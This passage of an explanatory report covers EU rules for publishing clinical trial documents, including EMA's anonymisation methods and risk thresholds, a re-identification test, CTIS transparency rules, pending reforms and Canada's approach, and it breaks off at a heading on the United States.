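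This makes the inference criterion easier for trial reports to meet. Singling out remains a problem because a record of one person's whole trial contains many details, and the combination is likely to be unique. Under the draft, a report that fails a criterion may still be anonymous, but the company has to analyse it further.

### Measuring the risk

A company that assesses the risk first considers who might try to identify participants. EMA describes four possibilities: an organisation with a financial motive, journalists interested in a well-known participant, someone who happens to recognise an acquaintance, and a group that wants to show that it can be done. EMA considers the last the most likely for public documents. Such a group needs to identify only one participant, who could be anyone in the trial.

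The company can then calculate the risk for each record, which is 1 divided by the number of participants who share the same quasi-identifiers. If a trial included four Danish women in their sixties, someone who knows that a particular Danish woman of that age took part has a one-in-four chance of picking her record. For public release, EMA advises companies to keep the highest risk of any record at or below 0.09. A company can choose a different threshold if it justifies the choice.

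Suppose a trial had 60 participants in one country, and the report gives each person's sex and age in ten-year bands.

| Sex | Age | Participants | Risk per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40–49 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Women | 50–59 | 9 | 0.11 |
| Women | 60–69 | 14 | 0.07 |
| Women | 70–79 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Men | 40–49 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Men | 50–59 | 9 | 0.11 |
| Men | 60–69 | 12 | 0.08 |
| Men | 70–79 | 5 | 0.20 |

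The highest risk is 0.50, for the two men in their forties. The company therefore widens the age bands to twenty years.

| Sex | Age | Participants | Risk per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40–59 | 14 | 0.0714 |
| Women | 60–79 | 18 | 0.0556 |
| Men | 40–59 | 11 | 0.0909 |
| Men | 60–79 | 17 | 0.0588 |

The highest risk is now 0.0909, slightly above the threshold of 0.09. Meeting the threshold without rounding requires at least 12 participants in every group, which gives a risk of 0.0833, but companies commonly accept 11 because 1/11 rounds to 0.09. The company in the example could meet the threshold without rounding by leaving out participants' sex, which would produce groups of 25 and 35.

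The average risk across all 60 records in the second table is only 0.067, but a few people can be easy to identify even when the average is low. The EDPB draft also treats a dataset as anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it.

Wider age bands make the individual records less useful, because readers can no longer tell from them whether the people who collapsed were in their early sixties or late seventies.

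The method is hardest to apply to rare diseases. A trial with fewer than 24 participants cannot be split into two groups of 12, so everyone would have to share the same published details. EMA also lets companies consider the size of the wider population. This can justify keeping more detail, because an outsider who does not know who took part has to tell participants apart from other patients as well as from each other.

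A threshold of one in eleven is reasonably cautious if the company has listed the right quasi-identifiers, though it may seem high given that EU case law requires the likelihood of identification to be "insignificant". The calculation assumes that somebody tries to identify a participant, knows that the person took part, and has all the right details about them. Most participants will also be in larger groups, where the chance is lower.

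### Changing details instead of deleting them

Blacking out a detail is the simplest way to protect a participant, but it removes information that readers may need. EMA prefers that companies replace the detail with a less exact version where they can.

**Generalisation** replaces an exact value with a broader one. A date of birth becomes a year, an age of 56 becomes "50 to 60", and a country may become a region or continent.

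**Date shifting** moves all of a participant's dates by the same number of days. If a woman started treatment on 3 March and went into hospital on 17 March, a shift of nine days gives 12 March and 26 March. Readers can still see that she went into hospital two weeks after starting treatment. The company should choose a different shift for each participant, because otherwise anyone who works out one person's real dates can work out everybody's. Alternatively, it can replace the dates with the number of days since the participant joined the trial.

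These techniques matter most for patient narratives, the short accounts of what happened to participants who died or suffered serious harm. A narrative might describe a 56-year-old Portuguese woman who developed pneumonia two weeks after her first dose. After generalisation and date shifting, it would describe a woman aged 50 to 60 from southern Europe with the same illness and interval. A researcher could still judge whether the drug might have caused the pneumonia, which would be impossible if the company had blacked out the whole narrative.

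EMA warns that swapping values between participants to hide their identities can destroy relationships in the data, such as the one between a patient's weight and a side effect.

### The anonymisation report

The company explains its choices in an anonymisation report, which EMA publishes with the trial documents. EMA's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* requires the report to cover the method, the direct and indirect identifiers, the risk assessment, the effect on the data's usefulness, and any deviations. The documents must pose a "low or very low" risk of re-identification, so a company can describe the risk in words without calculating it.

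EMA has less control over anonymisation than over commercial redactions. According to the EMA answers, the agency checks whether the company followed the guidance consistently and sends comments, which the company must address. But it does not formally endorse the result, and the company remains responsible for ensuring that nobody can identify a participant.

Companies have a reason to remove too much information. If somebody identifies a participant, the company may face a complaint and bad publicity, whereas missing information mainly harms readers.

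### What companies removed in the first year

In the first year, 43 of the 54 published procedures contained patient details that needed protection. EMA found that companies mainly used redaction in 41 of them and transformation, such as date shifting or generalisation, in the other two. Companies removed patient narratives in full in 27 procedures and in part in 11.

Companies calculated the risk of re-identification in only four procedures, all using the 0.09 threshold. In 34 they described it in words such as "low" or "medium", and in five they relied on the three criteria. EMA's *Analysis of clinical reports published in the context of Policy 0070* looked more closely at 29 of the procedures, excluding generics and medicines for rare diseases. Companies described the risk in words in 26 of these, and they disagreed even on what counted as a small trial.

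Companies also differed in how they treated adverse reactions:

| Treatment of adverse reactions | Procedures |
|---|---|
| Removed throughout the study reports | 11 |
| Removed only from patient narratives | 8 |
| Removed where the report used verbatim wording | 5 |
| Removed if sensitive or of special interest | 5 |
| Removed where they appeared in combination | 4 |
| Not removed | 10 |

Privacy redactions did far more damage to the published evidence than commercial ones, which affected only 134 pages. An adverse reaction such as a rash or a heart attack can help identify a participant, so removing it may sometimes be necessary. But companies hid every adverse reaction in 11 procedures and none in ten others, and differences between the trials are unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

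Much of this was probably due to timing. Many of the reports were older than EMA's manual, and blacking out text in a finished document is easier than rewriting it. EMA had expected companies to rely on redaction at first and move to better techniques as they gained experience.

### The 2025 changes

EMA revised its manual in May 2025. EMA's *Summary of changes to the ‘External guidance’* (2025) names risk assessment as the preferred method because it preserves more useful data than the three criteria. The revised manual also gives new advice on which details to keep or transform, explains more clearly what counts as a small population, and includes a mandatory form for the anonymisation report.

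The old manual already advised companies to black out individual details, where possible, instead of removing whole sections. Under EMA's 2025 answers, companies may no longer remove whole narratives by default and must justify any exceptional removal in the anonymisation report. The names of adverse events should normally stay visible in narratives and summary tables.

EMA also lists details that companies can usually release without much risk, such as common adverse events, laboratory values and procedures that everyone in the trial underwent. Companies can still leave out listings of individual patients' abnormal laboratory values, but must anonymise and publish the other patient listings in the body of the report.

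These rules should make the reports more useful, particularly for studying harms. They also put more detail about individuals online, which makes effective anonymisation more important.

### An attempt to identify participants

In *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report anonymized*, Branson, Good and colleagues (2020) tested the risk of re-identifying participants from an anonymised report of a trial of nepafenac, an eye drop for people with diabetes who were having cataract surgery. They came from the drug company Novartis, the anonymisation firm Privacy Analytics and an outside firm, Good Research.

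Privacy Analytics used software to find identifiers in the report and checked a sample of pages by hand to estimate how many the software had missed. It then generalised or removed details until the upper estimate of the risk of identifying a participant was no higher than 0.09. Good Research, which had no part in the anonymisation, tried to identify the 500 participants in the United States. It chose them because Americans should be easier to find, as more public information is available about them.

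The investigators searched social media and death records, and considered voter registers, hospital discharge records, requests to regulators and attempts to recruit the same participants again. They found possible matches for six of the 500 participants (1.2%). Four came from comparing the trial's five deaths with public death records, one from Facebook and one from Reddit. They rated their confidence in every match below 40%.

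Nobody checked whether the suspected matches were correct, because the company did not hold the participants' names. In earlier studies of other data, about 23% of suspected matches proved correct. At that rate, one or two of the six suspected matches would be correct, though Branson and colleagues consider this a high estimate. The search took 145 hours, or about 24 hours per suspected match.

The result suggests that careful, measured anonymisation protects participants in a large trial of a common condition. It is much weaker evidence about rare diseases, or about most of the reports published in the first year, for which companies had not calculated the risk. The investigators also had a limited budget and did not buy commercial data or break the law, as a determined intruder might.

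EMA received no reports of anyone identifying a participant during the first year, but this is weak evidence that nobody did. Its terms of use forbid such attempts, so someone who succeeded might have good reason not to report it.

### When coded data count as personal

In September 2025 the Court of Justice clarified in *EDPS v SRB* when coded information is personal data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing EU banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of the comments, identified by codes, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that the SRB had not told them their data would go to Deloitte.

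According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), coded data may be anonymous for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify the people behind the codes. But the Single Resolution Board (SRB) could identify the people whose coded comments it sent to Deloitte, so it had to tell them about the transfer when it collected the comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The Court set aside the General Court's judgment, which had favoured the SRB, and sent the case back.

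The ruling could make it easier to share coded patient data with a research institute that keeps the data secure and has no access to the key. It probably changes little for reports that EMA publishes online, because journalists or a participant's relatives or colleagues may read them. The EDPB cites an earlier case in which the Court judged a press release from the viewpoint of investigative journalists, since they were among its intended readers.

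EMA's ban on re-identification does not solve the problem either. The EDPB draft says that companies should use a contractual ban only to support technical measures, and should not treat it like a legal prohibition. The draft was open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

### Language models and re-identification

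Identifying someone from an anonymised report used to take hours of searching, much of which AI agents can now do. The EDPB expects agents to reduce the time and cost of re-identification further, and notes that AI may speed up combining public information from many sources. The 24 hours per match in the nepafenac test are therefore no longer a good guide to the effort involved. Someone using AI agents could now search for every participant in one or many reports, whereas a human investigator would have had to choose a few.

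Easier searching is a greater problem for qualitative assessments that rate the risk as low because the information would be hard to find. It does not undermine the 0.09 threshold, because the formula already assumes that the intruder knows all of a participant's quasi-identifiers. If 12 people share them, a faster search does not help the intruder tell those people apart.

But the formula works only if the company has found every relevant detail. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that a language model found patient identifiers missed by both de-identification software and the reference annotations used to test it. Methods like the one in the nepafenac test estimate the software's errors by comparing its output with pages that people have annotated, so the calculated risk will be too low if the annotators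 also miss identifiers. Trial reports contain few direct identifiers, so the error may be smaller there.

To protect participants, companies could also run a language model on a report before publication to look for identifiers they have missed, or ask AI agents to try to identify participants, as Good Research did by hand. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) addresses the use of language models to anonymise text against such agents.

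Reports already online are harder to protect. The EDPB warns that anonymous data can become personal again as technology improves, and it recommends regular reassessment. However, it does not expect companies to redo assessments made under the 2014 opinion. EMA can replace a file on its website but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

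## How the Clinical Trials Regulation publishes trial documents

The Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS), the public database under the Clinical Trials Regulation, releases information about a trial once a national regulator has decided whether the trial may go ahead. The sponsor (the company, university or hospital responsible for the trial) may still be years from selling a product, so most of its secrets concern what it plans to develop.

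### Public unless a listed ground applies

Article 81(4) of *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) makes the database public unless one of four grounds justifies confidentiality:

- protecting personal data
- protecting commercially confidential information
- protecting confidential communication between member states while they prepare their assessment of a trial
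- ensuring that member states can supervise trials effectively

An overriding public interest in disclosure can defeat only the commercial ground for withholding information. Anyone applying that ground must also consider whether the medicine already has a marketing authorisation. Article 81 separately bans the publication of participants' personal data, without exception. It also bars release of the application file until the regulator has decided on the trial, unless an overriding public interest requires earlier release.

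EMA expected 4,000 to 5,000 trial applications a year, far too many for staff to decide when to publish each document, so it wrote rules that the software could apply automatically, according to its *Appendix, on disclosure rules, to the "Functional specifications for the EU portal"* (2015). Staff can override the software if the member states concerned, with advice from EMA and the European Commission, find an overriding public interest. EMA's example is a very serious safety incident like the one in the TGN1412 trial, which left six healthy volunteers in London with organ failure in 2006. EU law has since required that, during a recognised public health emergency, the protocols of trials that could help to address it go online when each trial starts, as Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk explain.

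### The recital on study reports

The Regulation does not define commercially confidential information. EMA applies its usual definition to universities as well as companies, because unpublished results may help a university win research funds. Its draft guidance of April 2022 told sponsors to check whether the information was already public and then whether it was innovative. Information that was not innovative could still count as confidential if its release might harm the sponsor. Policy 0070 is stricter, since it requires companies to point to something new.

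Recital 68 is stricter about clinical study reports, whose data should "in general" not count as commercially confidential once the authorisation procedure ends, whether the company obtained authorisation, failed to obtain it or withdrew its application. Article 37(4) gives the company 30 days from that point to upload the report.

Recitals are the numbered statements at the start of an EU law that explain the legislators' reasons. They are not binding on their own. Courts use them to interpret the articles but cannot use them to override an article, so Recital 68 does not give readers a right to a complete report. It still matters because Article 81(4), which is binding, requires regulators to consider the medicine's authorisation status, and the recital explains what difference that status should make. A company that wants to redact a finished report should therefore have to explain why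 a particular passage is an exception.

The recital applies only "for the purposes of this Regulation", so it could not have decided the cases against PTC and MSD, which concerned requests under Regulation 1049/2001. But it puts into legislation much of what EMA had to defend in court.

### Two versions of a document

A sponsor can upload two versions of a document. National regulators assess the trial using the complete version, marked "not for publication". The public website shows only the version marked "for publication", which leaves out personal data and commercial secrets. EMA created this option to protect personal data, but sponsors also used it for commercial information.

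Sponsors also fill in an online form with separate fields for the trial's title, design, entry criteria, endpoints, products and hospitals. Nobody can redact these fields, so sponsors have to keep secrets out of them. EMA decides in advance which fields the public will see.

The organisation that submits a document also redacts it. EMA's *Revised CTIS Transparency Rules* (2023) contain no equivalent of the justification table or the rejection codes that EMA uses under Policy 0070. Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk describe the member states as responsible for accepting redactions, but found in 2023 that national regulators had no specific guidelines for doing so. A regulator that has to decide within weeks whether a trial is safe also has little reason to spend time checking redactions.

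EMA can edit published information on justified grounds, for example to remove a commercial secret published by accident. The rules describe no similar correction for a passage the sponsor should not have redacted. A reader who suspects excessive redaction can still request the document under Regulation 1049/2001.

### The first design and its seven-year delays

The 2015 rules provided for the publication of almost the whole application file, but let sponsors delay much of it. The permitted delay depended on the type of trial. EMA still uses the same three categories:

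- **Early trials** are mostly phase I trials, small studies of a drug's safety and of how the body handles it, often in healthy volunteers. The category also includes most trials that compare a generic or biosimilar with the original medicine.
- **Efficacy trials** are phase II and III trials, which test whether a drug works in patients and at what dose.
- **Post-authorisation trials** study medicines that are already on the market, mostly in their approved uses.

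Sponsors could withhold the protocol for up to seven years after an early trial or five years after an efficacy trial. The delay ended sooner if the trial supported a marketing authorisation. EMA chose five years because drug development usually takes about ten, and five is half of that. It allowed longer for early trials because they start sooner and are shorter. Sponsors of early trials in adults could also delay the results until 30 months after the trial, which is the normal 12 months for submitting results plus the 18 months for which an international patent application stays unpublished.

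The idea behind these delays was reasonable. Development plans lose commercial value over time, so a sponsor that waits can publish a nearly complete document instead of a heavily redacted one. The time limit also meant that information about abandoned drugs would eventually be published. EMA estimated that developers drop about 80% of the drugs that enter human trials.

In practice, according to Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk, national regulators granted the delays that sponsors proposed, looking only at the category of the trial. Sponsors had to choose the delay when they first applied and could not change it later in the system. The two lawyers concluded that deferral "essentially forms a rule of confidentiality". By December 2022, EMA was encouraging sponsors to redact documents instead of requesting long delays.

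EMA gave mainly practical reasons for abandoning the system. It was complex to manage, raised data security problems and left users unsure how to apply it.

### The 2023 consultation

From 3 May to 28 June 2023, EMA consulted the public on new rules and received 204 responses from sponsors, contract research organisations, academics, regulators, ethics committees, health professionals and patient organisations. EMA's summary does not separate the views of these groups, so it is unclear how far patients and researchers disagreed with companies.

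Overall, respondents wanted to see the main facts about each trial, the essential documents from the application, and the results, including study reports. Some also asked EMA to consider keeping deferral where sponsors had many documents to publish, because redacting them all would be too much work. This request probably came mostly from sponsors, who do the redacting.

EMA abolished deferral anyway but dealt with the workload by publishing far fewer documents. EMA's *Revised transparency rules for the EU Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS)* presents this as a gain for patients, who would get early access to the information they had said was most relevant.

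### The rules since 18 June 2024

The table shows when the main documents come out, and how long sponsors could withhold the protocol before.

| Type of trial | Protocol | Summary of results | Longest delay for the protocol under the old rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, adults only | 30 months after the trial ends | 30 months after the trial ends | 7 years after the trial |
| Early, with children or in a paediatric development plan | With the summary of results | When the sponsor submits it | 7 years after the trial |
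| Efficacy | When the first country decides on the trial | When the sponsor submits it | 5 years after the trial |
| Post-authorisation | When the first country decides on the trial | When the sponsor submits it | Until the results, usually 1 year after the trial |

For efficacy and post-authorisation trials, the database also publishes, at the time of the decision, the consent form, patient information sheet and recruitment arrangements. It publishes study reports for all types of trial as soon as the company uploads them.

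Suppose a regulator approves an efficacy trial in March 2025 and the trial ends in March 2028. Under the old rules, the sponsor could have withheld the protocol until March 2033, unless it obtained a marketing authorisation sooner. Under the current rules, the protocol is published when the trial is approved, in March 2025.

Early trials in adults still have an automatic, fixed 30-month publication delay, although EMA describes deferral as abolished for every category. The delay also covers notices of unexpected events and urgent safety measures. If something like the TGN1412 incident happened today, the public would soon see that the sponsor had halted the trial, but the notice describing the event would stay unpublished until 30 months after the trial's end unless the member states used the public interest override.

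CTIS no longer publishes:

- regulators' assessment reports and decision letters
- regulators' questions to sponsors, and the answers
- reports of inspections at trial sites
- the documents behind corrective measures, such as the suspension of a trial

The list of published documents also omits the investigator's brochure, which summarises what is known about an experimental drug, and the investigators' statements about their financial interests. The 2015 rules provided for publishing most of this material, sometimes after a delay.

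Readers can see whether a regulator approved a trial, but not its reasons. If the sponsor changed the protocol in response to the regulator's questions, only the final version is published. Applications that sponsors withdraw before a decision are not published, so a sponsor that expects a refusal can withdraw to avoid having one on the public record.

### What readers gained and lost

Patients looking for a trial and researchers checking its methods are probably better off. They get the protocol while the trial is still recruiting, and can compare it with the results as soon as these appear. According to EMA's *Faster access to clinical trial information in Europe*, the public could search about 4,000 trials on the day the new rules took effect, and EMA expected to add about 500 a month.

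The disadvantage is that sponsors can now protect secrets in these documents only by redacting them, as Hogan Lovells' *New transparency rules for EMA’s Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS)* points out. A sponsor could previously wait five years and then publish a nearly complete protocol, but now it may publish a redacted one at once, with redactions that have no expiry date. EMA acknowledges that heavily redacted documents are of limited use, so the benefit of earlier publication depends on how much sponsors remove.

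The list of unpublished documents is also hard to reconcile with Article 81(4), which gives four grounds for withholding information. Two of them cover draft assessments and inspection plans, but it is less clear which ground justifies withholding every final assessment report or every investigator's brochure in full. EMA's reasons are that such documents matter less to readers and take a lot of work to redact, and neither is among the four grounds. EMA could reply that anyone may still request the documents, but a request takes time, and the reader has to know what to ask for.

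Publishing fewer documents leaves sponsors and regulators less to argue about, but it has not ended the disputes. The rules already withhold doses, treatment duration and product strength at approval for certain trials, including those that combine phases I and II. A few days before the new website opened, the publication of product strengths was suspended because their confidentiality was still under discussion.

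### One study report on two websites

A study report that supports an EU-wide application can fall under both the Clinical Trials Regulation and Policy 0070. EMA planned from the start to base the database's anonymisation and redaction guidance on its Policy 0070 guidance, except where the Regulation allowed less redaction. A company should therefore be able to prepare one redacted report for both. In June 2023 Quigley told companies that EMA was preparing joint guidance to avoid duplication.

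The company has to upload its report to CTIS within 30 days of the authorisation, while EMA has 120 days from its committee's opinion to publish under Policy 0070. If the European Commission grants the authorisation within 90 days of the opinion, as it normally does, the CTIS deadline comes first. The company may then have to upload its report before EMA finishes reviewing the redactions, and the two websites could show different versions unless the company replaces the file.

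Policy 0070 requires readers to accept terms of use that ban commercial use, but under the 2015 rules anyone should be able to download documents from CTIS without entering into any agreement. A competitor who downloaded the same report from CTIS would not be bound by those terms, although data exclusivity would still stop it from relying on the data in an EU application.

CTIS also covers some reports that Policy 0070 excludes, such as those on generics and on medicines submitted only to national regulators. It includes them only if the trial took place under the Regulation, so a large collection will take years to build. Member states are responsible for penalising companies that fail to upload required documents. In 2023 Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk reported that some countries planned fines, while Poland had introduced penalties only for breaches of participants' safety.

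### Pending reforms

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a large reform of the Regulation as part of its Biotech Act. Jones Day's *The Proposed European Biotech Act 100 Days On* (2026) notes that the changes would apply to trials of all medicines, not only those involving biotechnology. The main aim is speed, and the maximum time for approving a multinational trial would fall from 106 to 75 days, according to *The EU's Biotech Act (Part 2)* (Thacker, Hines and colleagues, 2026).

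The European Commission's proposed *European Biotech Act* (2025) does not change Article 81(4). It amends only two other paragraphs of Article 81, on communication through the database and on the updates that sponsors enter. It also mentions the duty to upload study reports as one of the sponsor's continuing tasks. Faster approval would still bring some protocols online up to a month earlier, because the database publishes them at the time of the decision. EMA would also have to decide how to treat a new category of "minimal-intervention" trials, which would need only ethical approval.

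The proposal is not yet law. National delegations were due to discuss the changes to the Regulation on 9 and 10 July 2026, according to a note from the Council of the EU (2026). Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) describes an agreement on a separate directive. Thacker and colleagues expect that the reform could take effect in 2028.

The European Parliament approved a wider reform of EU medicines law on 25 November 2026, as Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026) reports. The Commission's proposal for the reform would replace Regulation 726/2004, which the General Court relied on when it refused to presume that trial reports are confidential. Companies may therefore argue for that presumption again under the new law. The new law's provisions on access to documents will also matter for requests to EMA,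 even if CTIS stays the same.

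## What the system delivered, and how Canada and the United States differ

According to EMA, its published reports had 3,641 users in their first year online, who viewed documents 22,164 times and downloaded them 80,537 times. EMA told patient and health professional groups that by early 2018, users with non-commercial research accounts had downloaded an average of 144 documents each, and general users had read an average of 11 on screen. The average dossier published in the first year contained about 60 documents, so 144 is roughly two dossiers' worth. A few people who downloaded everything could account for much of this average.

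### Who reads the reports

EMA surveyed users of the website between June and September 2017, and 131 people replied. About 62% worked for drug companies or as consultants in the field, 14% were researchers, 12% were patients or represented them, and 8% were health professionals. EMA had emailed the survey to academic and health professional organisations, so its recruitment probably does not explain the industry's large share.

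Many industry users wanted to see how other companies had written and redacted their reports. One consultant came "to get inspiration for my clinical data disclosure tasks". Others were watching competitors. Researchers mostly wanted data for their studies, and health professionals wanted to judge the evidence behind treatments they used.

Of the 100 respondents who had opened the reports, 75 found them useful and eight did not. The dissatisfied users complained about the anonymisation, the missing listings of individual patients, unhelpful file names and the number of separate files for each trial. Most respondents agreed that publication would build trust in EMA and let others reassess the data, but they were less sure that it would encourage new medicines.

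EMA intended some of the industry interest, since it wanted developers to learn from each other's trials. But some of the early traffic came from companies learning how to comply with the policy, which benefits patients only indirectly.

Drug companies, lawyers and consultants also dominate release on request, and their share of the pages released has grown. In 2016, they made 76% of requests but received 46% of the pages, while academics received 32%, according to figures from EMA's annual report cited in *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070* (Ferran and Nevitt, 2019). In 2025, according to EMA, the same commercial groups received 65% of the pages and academics 10%. Some researchers may now find what they need on the website without making a request.

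### What researchers found in study reports

Ferran, who works for a Danish consultancy, and Nevitt, a statistician at the University of Liverpool, reviewed 13 academic papers that had used unpublished study reports. The reports were obtained before Policy 0070 took effect, so the papers show what study reports can reveal, but not how useful EMA's published versions are.

In several cases the reports changed what was known about a drug. Journal articles had overestimated the benefit of the antidepressant reboxetine over placebo by up to 115% and underestimated its harms. Researchers who compared 20 trials of gabapentin with the resulting publications found that the articles reported outcomes selectively for unapproved uses. Two teams found that articles on orlistat, one of the drugs in the 2007 request to EMA, gave too little information on harms.

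Work on the antidepressant duloxetine shows why patient narratives matter. Companies translate investigators' descriptions of side effects into standard dictionary terms before counting them. In nine trials of the drug for depression, the narratives and the coded tables suggested different numbers of suicide-related events. In four trials for urinary incontinence, the tables listed a patient's "nervous breakdown" as a mental disorder, and eight events in five patients on the drug appeared only in the narratives.

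Full reports do not always overturn a conclusion. The incontinence study, like an earlier review of published articles, concluded that the drug's benefits did not outweigh its harms. Ferran and Nevitt warn that their 13 papers are a selective sample, in which most findings changed, and that manufacturers disputed some of the methods.

Few researchers were using such documents. Of 7,181 Cochrane authors invited to take a 2016 survey, 156 replied. Of those, 10% had used or requested regulatory documents, 85% had never considered doing so, and 12% knew where to find them. People interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply, so actual use may have been even lower.

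### Whether anonymised reports remain useful

The researchers whom Ferran and Nevitt interviewed did not object to anonymised reports as such. One team had worked from redacted reports on a company's website and did not recall the redactions affecting its analysis. But all the researchers said that some or all of their work would have been impossible without the narratives or patient listings. Companies had removed the narratives in full from half of the first year's dossiers.

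Ferran and Nevitt think it most important that an anonymised report keeps the original's conclusions and closely matches its numerical results. For detailed studies of harms, they also think it essential that readers can follow the order and spacing of events in each participant's trial. They point out that EMA asks companies to consider how useful the data will be but doesn't define usefulness. Tables of overall results are enough to check a published benefit, but a report without accounts of individual participants is nearly useless for studying rare harms.

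Study reports can omit less common side effects even without redaction. *Benefits and harms of Risperidone and Paliperidone*, a pooled analysis of two antipsychotics, drew on 35 study reports with a median length of 825 pages. In 29 of them the narratives were missing from the appendix, and three had lost whole pages or some results. But 22 reports listed only side effects that affected more than 5% of patients in a treatment group, and the other 13 listed only those that affected more than 2%. The researchers could compensate because they also had the raw patient data for 34 of the trials, which Policy 0070 does not provide.

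EMA's recent figures suggest that companies now anonymise more carefully. In 2025 they calculated the risk of identification, alone or together with a descriptive rating, in 48 of the 88 procedures that contained personal data, compared with 4 of 43 in the first year.

### Danish protocols without EMA's checks

A Danish study indicates what companies hide when they do not have to justify each passage to a regulator like EMA. Marquardsen, Ogden and Gøtzsche (2018), in *Redactions in protocols for drug trials*, used Denmark's freedom of information law to request protocols that research ethics committees had approved between October 2012 and March 2013. For 34 company-sponsored trials, the results were:

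| Outcome of the request | Protocols |
|---|---|
| Released with redactions | 17 |
| Released in full | 9 |
| Company refused access | 5 |
| Documents missing | 3 |

MDedge's *Trial protocols redacted by industry sponsors* reports that some companies took legal action to keep their protocols private. By contrast, 34 of 36 protocols for non-commercial trials arrived without redactions, according to the Royal Society of Medicine's *Drug trial protocol redactions by industry sponsors exposed*.

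Marquardsen and colleagues checked 22 key items in each protocol. Companies most often hid the data analysis, the handling of missing data, the definition of outcomes, the detection of side effects, the rules for stopping early, and the sponsor's access to results while the trial was running. EMA treats most of this material as open.

The researchers found no legitimate reason for any of the redactions. This judgment may be too sweeping, because the trials were new and the companies had more plans to protect than they do when EMA reviews a finished dossier. Gøtzsche was also a long-standing critic of the industry who had made the 2007 request to EMA. But the redacted sections differed widely between protocols from the same company, which is hard to explain if the company was protecting particular secrets.

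The nearest present-day equivalent is the EU's trial database, where sponsors redact their own protocols without filling in a justification table. The Danish result is a good reason to check how much sponsors remove.

### The cost of publishing

EMA originally aimed to publish each dossier within 60 days of the European Commission's decision on the medicine, but it missed this target from the start. It began processing dossiers in July 2016, starting with committee opinions from September 2015, and lacked the resources to clear them quickly. Not long after the first year, EMA had published dossiers for 64 of the 337 procedures it counted under the policy. RAPS's *EMA Report* gives the pace between October 2017 and May 2018 as about six dossiers a month. At that rate, the remaining 273 would have taken almost four years, even without new applications.

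Then EMA had to leave London because of Brexit. It shifted staff and money to the relocation, cut back publication in 2018 and suspended it in December. The pandemic prolonged the suspension, so for medicines unrelated to COVID-19 it lasted almost five years. EMA also released fewer pages on request, about 111,000 in 2020 compared with about 318,000 in 2019, and blamed both data protection rules and the move, according to Citeline's *EMA Cites EU Data Protection Rules, HQ Relocation For 2020 Transparency Dip*.

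EMA published more about COVID-19 products than its policy requires. It released clinical data from every type of procedure, because companies were repeatedly submitting new results under rapid review. For the mRNA vaccines Comirnaty and Spikevax, it also published some manufacturing and laboratory data, such as measurements of leftover DNA. It published 209 such documents in 2025, according to its *Key figures in 2025*. EMA can therefore publish parts of the dossier that it normally releases only on request, at least when public interest is intense.

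Since the restart in September 2023, output has exceeded that of the first year. The 2024 figures come from EMA's *Key figures in 2024*.

| Period | Procedures | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to October 2017 | 54 | 3,279 |
| 2024 | 73 | 5,817 |
| 2025 | 92 | 5,370 |

Use of the website rose in 2024 and levelled off in 2025. EMA's annual figures do not include the number of commercial redactions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the low rate of the early years has lasted.

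The suspension left a backlog of more than 1,800 procedures, according to Fernández López. At the 2025 rate, EMA would need about 20 years to publish them all. EMA considered publishing them in order or by priority, but judged that this would take too many resources and might not produce what people wanted in time. Its management board instead endorsed a system in which anyone can request a dossier through a web form, and EMA then publishes it for everyone (EMA, 2024).

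This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it abandons EMA's earlier plan to publish all the clinical data submitted since January 2015 (Castle, Blaney and Dirkzwager, 2024, *EMA Clinical Data Publication Policy to Cover All New Marketing Authorization Applications*). A researcher looking for an unknown problem, rather than studying a particular drug, now has an incomplete collection to search. The gap is widest for medicines assessed during the suspension, many of which are still fairly new.

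### Canada

Canada's regulations set a limit on confidentiality. Vanessa's Law, passed in 2014, already allowed the health minister to give companies' confidential information to people who protect or promote public health. Peter Doshi, one of the Tamiflu reviewers, used it to request study reports on three human papillomavirus vaccines and two influenza drugs. Health Canada would release them only if he signed a confidentiality agreement, and he refused.

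In July 2018 the Federal Court ruled for Doshi in *Doshi v Canada (Attorney General)*. The judge, Sébastien Grammond, found Health Canada's blanket confidentiality requirement unreasonable because Parliament had passed the law partly to make clinical trials more transparent. Health Canada had also ignored the effect on Doshi's freedom of expression. The court ordered it to release the documents without a confidentiality agreement.

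The ruling covered one researcher's request. General publication came with regulations that took effect in March 2019, which Health Canada had begun developing in 2017. Under the Food and Drug Regulations, clinical information in an application stops being confidential business information after the final decision on the drug, with two exceptions:

- information that the company did not use to support the proposed use of the drug
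- descriptions of tests, methods or assays that only that company uses

These exceptions resemble the strongest claims for redaction under EMA's policy, such as exploratory objectives and unpublished laboratory methods. But EMA can also accept other redactions if the company justifies them well, while Canada allows only the listed exceptions. A company that won approval with an ingenious trial design cannot keep the design secret in Canada, even if it can prove that rivals would profit.

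The closed list makes decisions more predictable and leaves less to argue about, but some companies will lose protection for information with real commercial value. The regulations also allow but do not require Health Canada to publish, so a staff shortage could delay publication there too. Even then, the company could not argue that the delayed pages were still confidential.

Health Canada and EMA are testing whether one review of a company's redactions can serve both agencies. According to EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* (2025), the company learns in advance which agency will review the redactions, then sends each agency its own final package. If one agency's package contains extra documents, that agency reviews any new commercial redactions in them. The two agencies also share a form for the anonymisation report.

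The pilot saves work and should reduce a problem that Ferran and Nevitt foresaw, in which agencies with different rules publish different versions of the same report. But EMA and Health Canada apply different legal tests. If EMA accepts a redaction that fits neither Canadian exception, Canadian readers could lose a passage that Canada's rules would have made public. Comparing reports from the pilot with earlier ones would show whether this happens.

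### The United States

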